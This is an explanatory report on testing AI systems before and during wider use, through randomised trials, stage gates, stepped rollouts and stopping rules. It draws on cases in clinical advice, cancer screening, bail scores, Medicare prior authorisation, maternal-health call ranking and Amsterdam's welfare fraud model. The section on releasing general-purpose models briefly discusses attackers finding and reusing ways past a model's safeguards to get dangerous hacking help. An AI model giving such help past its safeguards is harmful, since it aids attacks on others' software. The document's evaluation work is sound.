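The researchers randomised only the order in which the physician saw the two plans. Each patient had a plan from before the advice and one from after it, so the study needed no separate control group. This removes differences between patients, so a few hundred people can support a fairly precise comparison. Because of a software error, physicians always saw the original plan first until late February, so the researchers used only the 491 later patients for the ratings.

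The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed the prescriptions for 54%. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice made no difference to missing diagnoses. It reduced the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine by 2.5 points, but it also led to more useless tests.

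Academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the written plans for 59 of them and found that the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower among the revised plans. But for the same 59 patients, the physicians at the clinic found a drop of less than four points, again within the range of chance.

Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, gave mixed results. The advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not help them find more of the patients who had these conditions. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

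These results make it more plausible that AI Consult improved clinical notes more than patient care, since the Kenyan panel also judged from written records. But the results aren't conclusive, because the academic physicians had more training and may have been right to value the model's advice on treating high blood pressure, which takes years to show benefits. They also reviewed patients whom the researchers had picked because their estimated harm was high or had changed, so their ratings may not apply to other patients.

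A larger limitation is that the study measured treatment plans rather than patients' recovery, because for ethical reasons nobody used the model's advice to treat anyone. The health workers also had to commit to a plan before seeing any advice, and they might have made better use of it while still undecided.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows what a large trial can establish about a rare outcome. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI scored each scan, marked suspicious areas, and sent most scans to one radiologist and the highest-scoring ones to two.

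The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow quickly between screenings and others were already visible at the earlier screening, so a system that overlooks cancers should lead to more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

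| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the AI procedure narrowly met it because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI does not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that AI makes them rarer. Although the trial included more than 100,000 women, the comparison rests on roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

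That was enough for the decision at hand because AI also saved work. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, AI reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found at screening by 29%. The panel takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit because most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some small cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding them leads to needless treatment. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit, but the trial was too small to establish one and did not measure whether fewer women die.

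The researchers checked safety before the final outcome was known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, so there was no sign that the AI procedure was missing cancers. Such a check suits a stage gate because cancers found at screening are known within weeks, while interval cancers are known only after two years.

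### Risk scores for judges

Courts provide one of the few examples of such trials outside medicine. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home on a promise to return or must first deposit money (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment is a simple formula that uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

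*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the algorithm's score for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In 1,891 cases from the first year, the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

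A summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), describes modest changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% went home without paying when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. In cases with the score, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in cases without it. This difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

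Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score may be poor at separating high risks from low ones, and bail itself may have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without payment but behave if they had to pay a small bail. If so, even a perfect prediction could hardly have reduced crime, because the bail decision changes so few people's behaviour.

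Trials like this also solve a problem that studies of past records cannot. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records cannot show the second kind of mistake, just as welfare records cannot show how refused applicants would have fared with the money. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that random assignment still makes it possible to compare mistakes.

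Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an unknown number of them, Q, would commit a crime if released without bail. Random assignment makes Q about the same in both groups.

- Without the score, judges release 750 people, of whom 200 commit a crime and 550 don't. Of the 1,000 − Q people who would have behaved well, 550 went home, so judges wrongly demanded bail from 450 − Q. Total mistakes: 200 + 450 − Q = 650 − Q.
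- With the score, judges release 740 people, of whom 190 commit a crime and 550 don't. Total mistakes: 190 + 450 − Q = 640 − Q.

Judges with the score make 10 fewer mistakes, whatever Q is. The calculation assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate. They also estimated that automatically following the score's recommendations would have produced more mistakes than the judges made, mostly by requiring bail unnecessarily.

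A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a somewhat different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from paper files alone. Its figures imply that judges released about 24% of people without cash bail when they saw the score and 18% when they did not, so the score spared some people from having to pay. About 17% of people with the score and 16% without it were arrested again within two years, a difference that chance could explain. However, the data do not exclude a rise in new arrests of up to about two percentage points, so it remains unclear whether releasing more people without cash bail was worth the possible increase in arrests.

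In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the score, a weakness that the Kenyan researchers avoided. Judges could have applied what they learned from the score to cases without it, which would make the score look less influential than it was.

Dane County decided to widen use of the score before it had the trial's results. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that judges would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The summary of the final report appeared four years later. The trial was well designed, but no stage gate made wider use depend on its results.

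### Schools as an example of thin evidence

Elsewhere, evidence of this kind is scarce. Researchers at Stanford University maintain a collection of papers on AI that are relevant to schools. According to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, it held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, more than twice the 818 in their previous review. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reports that only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect. That percentage makes the field look worse than it is, because many of the other papers were not designed to measure an effect. But 52 is a small number for all subjects, ages and kinds of tool, and some of those studies did not use random assignment.

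The number of studies is growing quickly. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review published in March 2026, counted 20, none of which studied students in American schools. Five of the new studies do. The review noted that much of the research consisted of studies of adults and short experiments, some lasting 20 minutes.

The earlier review also found that students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI to help them, but had mixed results when they had to work without it. This gap is much like the one between notes and patients in Kenya. A school that measured only homework quality could wrongly conclude that its students were learning. The November update again found limited benefits for students and somewhat better results for teachers, who can save time, as Meltzer reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save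 teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (2026).

Combining many weak studies doesn't make up for the shortage of strong ones. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws in the research. Pooling reduces random error, but if most of the original studies are biased in the same direction, the combined result will have the same bias and look more certain.

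### Whether trials are too slow

Fosset and colleagues objected that a model may be out of date by the time its trial is published. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and their article appeared more than a year later. They call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

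How serious the delay is depends on what causes it. Enrolment in Kenya took 12 weeks, and the last patients needed only two more weeks of follow-up. Analysis and publication took most of the remaining time, and an organisation running its own trial can act on the results before a journal publishes them. In MASAI, much of the delay was unavoidable because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

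One reply is to test the workflow instead of the model. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model without changing anything else. Some of the trial's findings, such as officers' reluctance to follow red alerts, concern the parts that stay the same. If that reluctance was the main obstacle, a more capable model would not remove it, and the trial's result remains useful. Findings about safety carry over less well, as Tessa's generated answers showed, so an organisation that swaps the model should at least repeat the silent trial and the review of alerts.

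Stored data can also help relate an old trial's results to a new version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which matter most for MASAI's main outcome, the share hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). The comparison provides good evidence, without another five-year trial, that the update did not make the software worse at scoring scans. It cannot show whether radiologists respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

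Researchers can also keep a trial running permanently. In a platform trial, they add new versions and drop old ones while still randomly assigning some people to ordinary practice for comparison. The approvals, staff and data collection are already in place when a new version arrives, which saves months. In Britain, the Health Foundation, a charity, is working with others to evaluate AI tools in health care faster (Ereira, 2026, *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality*).

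A platform trial does not reduce the number of people that each comparison needs, though. If Penda tested three versions at once against ordinary practice, each group would have about 26 officers, and the comparisons would be even less able to detect a small benefit than the 2025 trial was. Several clinic chains would have to join to make the groups large enough. Researchers who check the data repeatedly also need stricter thresholds, as the section on widening use explains. Fast trials therefore work best for outcomes that are common and appear early, such as whether a welfare applicant receives the right payment within a month. For rare or late harms, an organisation that updates its model every month will always have to rely partly on evidence about earlier versions.

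## Widening use in steps

Organisations rarely give a new system to everyone on the same day, because they can train staff and connect databases at only a few sites at a time. During the rollout, they can compare how people fare at sites that have the system and at sites that still work the old way. The order in which sites receive the system should be random so that the comparison is fair.

### Starting sites in random order

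In a stepped-wedge design, every site begins with the old practice and later switches to the new system, and a random draw decides which site switches when. Suppose a welfare agency has four offices and switches one of them each month:

| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | old | **AI** | **AI** | **AI** | **AI** |
| Office B | old | old | **AI** | **AI** | **AI** |
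| Office C | old | old | old | **AI** | **AI** |
| Office D | old | old | old | old | **AI** |

From February to April, some offices have the system and others don't, so the agency can compare them under the same conditions. Managers who would refuse a trial that left half the offices out may accept this one, because every office has the system by May.

The design's main weakness is that offices mostly use the old practice in the early months and the system in the later ones, so other changes over time can look like effects of the system. Suppose the system has no effect, but a simpler application form lowers wrongful refusals in every office by one percentage point a month, from 6% in January to 2% in May. The ten office-months without the system then average 5% and the ten with it average 3%, so the system appears to prevent two wrongful refusals per 100 applicants.

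Comparing offices within the same month removes this error, though January and May then contribute little because all four offices work the same way in those months. The comparison does not correct for changes that affect only some offices, such as a factory closure near office C. Four offices are also too few, because they can switch in only 24 different orders. Even if switching had no effect, the results would fit the actual order best one time in 24 by chance.

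A fixed timetable can also conflict with stage gates. If wrongful refusals double at office A in February, office B should not switch in March just because it was scheduled to. The agency can avoid this conflict by leaving enough time between steps for mistakes to surface and by stating in advance which result would cancel the next step.

Many organisations compare results only before and after launch. Wilder and Zhou show how this can hide harm. If outcomes were already improving, they will probably look better after the launch even if the system slowed the improvement. At a minimum, researchers should project the earlier trend forward and compare the new results with that projection. A better method is to compare the change at the launch site with the change at a site that did not launch the system, but this works only if both sites would have changed by the same amount without it.

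### Medicare's test in six states

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, is widening the use of AI without a random draw. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation, in which a doctor needs the insurer's approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 it began to require approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulation and skin substitutes. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. CMS plans to run the test, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), until the end of 2031.

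The companies earn a share of the savings. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, cites a finding by Congress's auditors that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company can therefore earn more by refusing more requests, whether or not the patients needed the treatment. CMS added two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The second doesn't protect patients who never appeal.

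*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the six states had chronically high rates of these procedures. Starting there makes sense for saving money, but the effect may be smaller in states with fewer doubtful procedures to cut.

Neprash and Barnett published the first study of the results in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Levin-Scherz reports that in the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that WISeR does not cover showed no significant change, which is a useful check because a general decline in medical care in the six states would have reduced them too.

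The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without. This gap is serious because WISeR is supposed to reduce wasteful care, while the study measured all care of certain kinds, wasteful or not. Companies could have produced much the same figures by refusing one request in five at random.

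Other evidence points to harm, though it cannot show how common it is. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the test "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for government records and obtained about 1,000 pages. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. According to Hanson, records released later show that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials.

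A slower start could have limited these problems. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* set a target date of 5 January for the companies' online portals, four days after the test began. All six states started together, so problems at four companies reached patients almost at once. If CMS had begun with one state and added the next only when reviews were arriving on time, it would have found many of the same faults with fewer patients waiting. CMS did delay two services, but KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* puts them at less than 1% of spending on the covered services.

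The National Law Review reports that the companies must give CMS data for the planned evaluation, particularly on how they handle requests. These data can reveal delays and high refusal rates. CMS says WISeR will test "an innovative approach" to reducing waste, but this aim does not specify what result would count as failure. A testable version might be that no more than 2% of refused patients needed the treatment. To check this, independent doctors would have to examine a random sample of refusals and find out what happened to the patients.

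### Choosing which mothers to call in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, went through more of the stages before widening its use of an algorithm called SAHELI. The charity sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. About 22% drop out within three months (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*). A call from a health worker can encourage a mother to keep listening or fix a practical problem, such as messages that arrive at a bad time. ARMMAN can make only a limited number of these calls each week, so it uses SAHELI to choose who gets them.

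The algorithm counts a mother as listening in a given week if she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message. It then estimates how likely she is to listen the following week with a call and without one. Suppose two mothers have stopped listening. The first has a 70% chance of resuming without a call and a 75% chance with one, while the second has a 10% chance without a call and a 35% chance with one. The second mother ranks higher because a call raises her chance much more. The actual ranking uses the Whittle index, which also includes the call's effect on later weeks. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a restless multi-armed bandit, "restless" because mothers' habits change whether or not anyone calls them.

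#### Past records and the first trial

In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) began with the records of 4,238 mothers. Few had received calls, so the researchers pooled data from mothers with similar listening habits. The best of four grouping methods matched the mothers' behaviour without calls to within about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.22 for the others.

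This test covered mothers whose habits the researchers already knew. For a newly registered mother, SAHELI has only registration details, such as her age, education and income. Verma, Singh and colleagues later tested predictions from those details and found an average error of 0.40. Errors that large could easily have made the ranking useless, and only a trial could show whether they did.

In April 2021 the researchers randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. Health workers made no extra calls to the first group, called the second in order of enrolment, and called the third in the order the algorithm chose. The second group mattered because, as Mate, Madaan and colleagues put it, a simple manual strategy would be enough if it worked. A later trial compared two ways of training the algorithm. The original method trains it to predict each mother's behaviour accurately, while the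 newer one, decision-focused learning, trains it to choose the list of calls that leads to the most listening.

| Trial and group | Mothers | Calls per week | Lapses prevented | Calls per lapse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: no extra calls | 7,667 | 0 | – (1,944 lapses) | – |
| First trial: order of enrolment | 7,668 | about 225 | 101 (5%) | about 16 |
| First trial: algorithm | 7,668 | about 225 | 622 (32%) | about 2.5 |
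| Second trial: no extra calls | 3,000 | 0 | – (1,765 lapses) | – |
| Second trial: original training | 3,000 | 300 | 181 (10%) | about 10 |
| Second trial: decision-focused training | 3,000 | 300 | 560 (31%) | about 3 |

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calls continued for seven weeks in the first trial and six in the second. To count lapses, the researchers measured how far the number of listening mothers had fallen since the start in each week, then added up the weekly figures.

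The fairest test compares the algorithm with calling mothers in order of enrolment, because both groups received the same number of calls. The algorithm prevented six times as many lapses, but the p-value was 0.098, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Mate, Madaan and colleagues count this as significant at a 10% threshold, which is looser than the usual 5%. The second trial is another reason for caution, because the original training method prevented only 10% of lapses, compared with 32% in the first trial, even though health workers called a larger share of the mothers each week.

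#### Why one mother's call affects another's chance

Most statistical tests assume that each participant's result is independent of everyone else's. A fixed number of calls breaks this assumption. Suppose Asha and Bina are both in the algorithm's group, Asha ranks just above Bina, and one call is left. Asha gets it. If the random draw had put Asha in another group, Bina would have got the call instead. Bina's result therefore depends on who else is in her group, even if the two women never meet. (Effects that spread from person to person are a separate problem, which the section on missed harms discusses.)

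*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) concludes that such a trial provides one independent observation of each way of allocating calls, rather than one for each mother. Some mothers rank so low that they would get no call in any group, so differences in how much they listen only add noise to comparisons between the groups. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes finding mothers who could swap groups without changing anyone's calls, and averaging their results.

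This method raises the first trial's estimate of lapses prevented from 622 to 815. Nobody knows the true number, but a change of almost a third suggests that the original estimate was quite uncertain. Wilder and Zhou would ideally choose at random which whole populations use the algorithm, but they recognise that a single charity often has only one population.

#### Wider use

Before ARMMAN put SAHELI into regular use in April 2022, the researchers removed records that network outages had distorted and excluded mothers who had not listened for six weeks. They also lengthened the minimum gap between calls to the same mother from three weeks to twelve, because a first call brought back 30% of mothers who had stopped listening and a repeat call brought back only 20%. By 2023 about 20,000 mothers were joining each month and health workers were making 1,000 calls a week, or roughly one call for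 every five new mothers, which is close to the ratio in the first trial.

During the rollout, the researchers compared 5,000 mothers under SAHELI with an equal number who received no calls from health workers. Over three months, the SAHELI group had 30.5% fewer lapses, close to the first trial's result. This tested whether the calls still worked on a larger scale, but not whether the algorithm chose whom to call better than a simple list would have.

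The gain was also small in absolute terms. Mothers in the SAHELI group listened for an average of 12 seconds more over the three months, although most of them probably never received a call. Verma, Singh and colleagues describe this as a 46.4% increase in exposure to the messages, but they divided the extra listening by the other group's decline in listening rather than by its total listening time. The quarter of mothers who had listened least gained more, about 39 seconds each.

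The researchers expected SAHELI to serve a million mothers by the end of 2023. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues put the total at just over 350,000 for the whole project, which ended in summer 2025.

#### From listening to health

Every test up to this point had measured listening. An early study of health behaviour was inconclusive, so Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues ran a larger trial, reported in *Beyond Listenership* (2025), with 34,453 mothers who had registered in late 2023. The mothers were split into two halves. In one half, health workers called about 35% of the eligible mothers. In the other, the algorithm picked mothers in the same way but nobody called them. Interviewers who did not know which half a mother was in later asked 23 questions about health and the programme.

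The researchers highlight three improvements among mothers who registered in the first two months:

- 31% of the mothers who got a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24% of the others (p = 0.041).
- 28% were still taking iron, compared with 23% (p = 0.098).
- 84% gave an answer about their baby's birth weight that the survey scored as correct, compared with 77% (p = 0.008).

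Among mothers who registered in the third month, there was no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these mothers were already listening more.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the calls led to significant improvements in health behaviour, but the evidence is weak. With 23 questions, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and only two did. If the researchers had divided the 5% threshold by the number of questions, a strict correction for multiple tests, none would have passed. The birth-weight question also did not measure knowledge, because the survey scored an answer as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms. When interviewers asked mothers whether they knew the weight, 99% in both groups said yes.

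The comparison also leaves out the about 23% of selected mothers who did not answer the health worker's call, but the other group has no equivalent exclusion. Mothers who answer calls may look after their health better anyway. Matching mothers by their ranking and surveying only those who answered a later call probably removed some of this difference, but not necessarily all.

ARMMAN widened use because of a process measure, two years before the larger trial of health behaviour. That order is defensible for phone calls, since a useless call wastes only a few minutes of a health worker's time. It would be much harder to justify for a system that renews prescriptions.

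### Checking the results more than once

An organisation that widens use in steps will look at its data at every stage gate, and each look is another chance to draw a wrong conclusion. Suppose a system makes no difference, and an agency tests for a difference five times, after equal batches of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, nearly three times the risk the agency meant to accept. It would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the tests used separate data, but each test includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. Some of these false alarms would make a useless system look beneficial and lead the agency to widen its use.

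Two classic corrections bring the total risk back to 5%. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 to use the same stricter threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 to begin with an extremely strict threshold and relax it as data accumulate. For five looks, the p-value has to fall below these limits:

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
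| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to act early but make the last look stricter. A p-value of 0.03 at the fifth and last look would pass under O'Brien-Fleming but fail under Pocock. O'Brien-Fleming is usually better for deciding whether to widen use, because early results come from few people and from staff who are still learning. Signs of harm may justify a looser threshold, since waiting for strong proof puts more people at risk.

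These tables work only if the agency plans its looks in advance. Always-valid tests let it check after every case and stop whenever it likes. Software companies use them for online experiments, in which engineers tend to watch the results continuously. One version works like a bet. Suppose the agency wants to rule out that its system wrongly refuses 4% or more of applicants:

1. The agency starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
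2. After each case without a wrongful refusal, it multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.96, a gain of about 2%.
3. After each wrongful refusal, it halves the stake.
4. It widens use if the stake reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 4%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.96 × 0.98/0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 1. At a higher rate, the agency loses on average. In a fair or losing game, a player who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The agency can therefore check as often as it likes and still has at most a 5% risk of widening use of a system whose true rate is 4% or higher. If the true rate is 2%, reaching 20 takes about 470 cases on average.

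This freedom means the agency needs stronger evidence. With no wrongful refusals, the stake reaches 20 after 146 cases, whereas a test with a single planned look could rule out a 4% rate after 74. The stake-based test also assumes that mistakes are discovered immediately.

### Releasing general-purpose models by user group

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models also widen access in steps, but they often choose the first users for their trustworthiness or their needs. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its ability to hack into computer systems had increased sharply. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that the model was about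 seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes added safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

The stated purpose of the first step was to protect software, not to test whether wider release would be safe. Anthropic could learn from early access how well the model finds flaws in real software, but not how criminals would use it, because it had chosen the users to keep such people out. Even a perfect record among those organisations would be weak evidence that general release was safe. In the welfare example, the first office's applicants resemble the next office's, so the first office's results are much better evidence of what will happen at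 the next.

The case for the second step depended on a different claim, that the safeguards would catch dangerous requests. Developers can turn this into a falsifiable hypothesis, for example that expert testers will get dangerous help in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, about 3,000 attempts without a success would support that figure for similar attacks. But attackers look for methods the testers missed and can reuse any that work, so the rate in real use could be much higher.

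A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with an update in 2025 (described in the next section), but withdrawing the model does not undo a working attack it has already helped someone write. The developer therefore needs most of its evidence about this kind of harm before the general release.

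## Deciding to stop

A stage gate protects people only if a bad result really does halt the deployment. Statistical boundaries settle how strong the evidence must be, but somebody still has to act on it. An organisation therefore needs four things in place before the first real case:

- a signal, meaning a measurement that would reveal the problem early enough to matter
- a threshold that separates a tolerable result from an intolerable one
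- a person or body with the power to stop, who gains nothing from going on
- an older process that can take the work back.

The welfare office's hypothesis about wrongful refusals already supplies the first two. The office could let an auditor decide when to stop, chosen from outside the department that saves money by using the system. It would also have to keep enough caseworkers to take over if the system stopped. In Utah, the medical board called for the prescription pilot to be suspended but had no power to order it. The office with that power had no threshold for using it.

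### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would do the first screening. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay the excess.

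Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for spotting childcare benefits fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries MIT Technology Review's account of the project, from a joint investigation with Trouw and Lighthouse Reports. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

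#### Choosing a measure of fairness

Leaving out nationality does not prevent bias, because other characteristics can be associated with nationality. Amsterdam therefore had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
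|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

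No adjustment could have equalised all four. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. To flag 15% of each group wrongly, the model would have to flag 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants (0.15/0.53) and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch ones (0.15/0.40). The model would then meet the city's definition of fairness, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one. The labels were also open to doubt, since the city admitted that its staff had applied them subjectively.

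#### The test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing a process. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

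To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, for illustration, that the records cover 100 Western nationals and 100 other people, and that investigators found problems with 40 of the Western nationals and 60 of the others. If each problem case counts 1.25 times for Western nationals and 0.83 times for the others, each group has a weighted total of about 50 problem cases. The weights are swapped for cases without problems, so those also total about 50 in each group. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics associated with nationality as signs of risk.

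After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Before it had any live results, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, a public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check judged applications better than city staff and treated groups more equally. In the entry, the city promised close monitoring but did not name a result that would end the pilot.

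#### The live pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023 (sources differ on the exact months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own analysis.

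The excess flags are easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half the cases in the training data deserved an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the model overestimated how often applications had problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags.

The 22% gap in wrong flags between women and men may have been partly due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged as many as 200 of the 1,600 people, and that half the applicants were women. The gap would then mean 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged, and a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With fewer wrong flags, a 22% gap would be even more likely to occur by chance.

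openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that wrong flags decreased, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures for any of this, so the journalists' account of performance, which rests on counts that the city produced for them, is better supported. On bias, "inconclusive" is a fair description of a gap of 22% in a pilot of this size.

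The city also had no independent caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but in the Pulitzer Center version, a human reviewed the same applications. Both accounts could be partly right, since the Algorithm Register entry describes staff checking what the model had flagged. Such a check can catch wrong flags, but it can't show whom the caseworkers would have flagged on their own. The pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' earlier screening had been, and nobody could tell whether the model had reduced or worsened that bias.

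#### Who ended it

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council backed the decision the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty.

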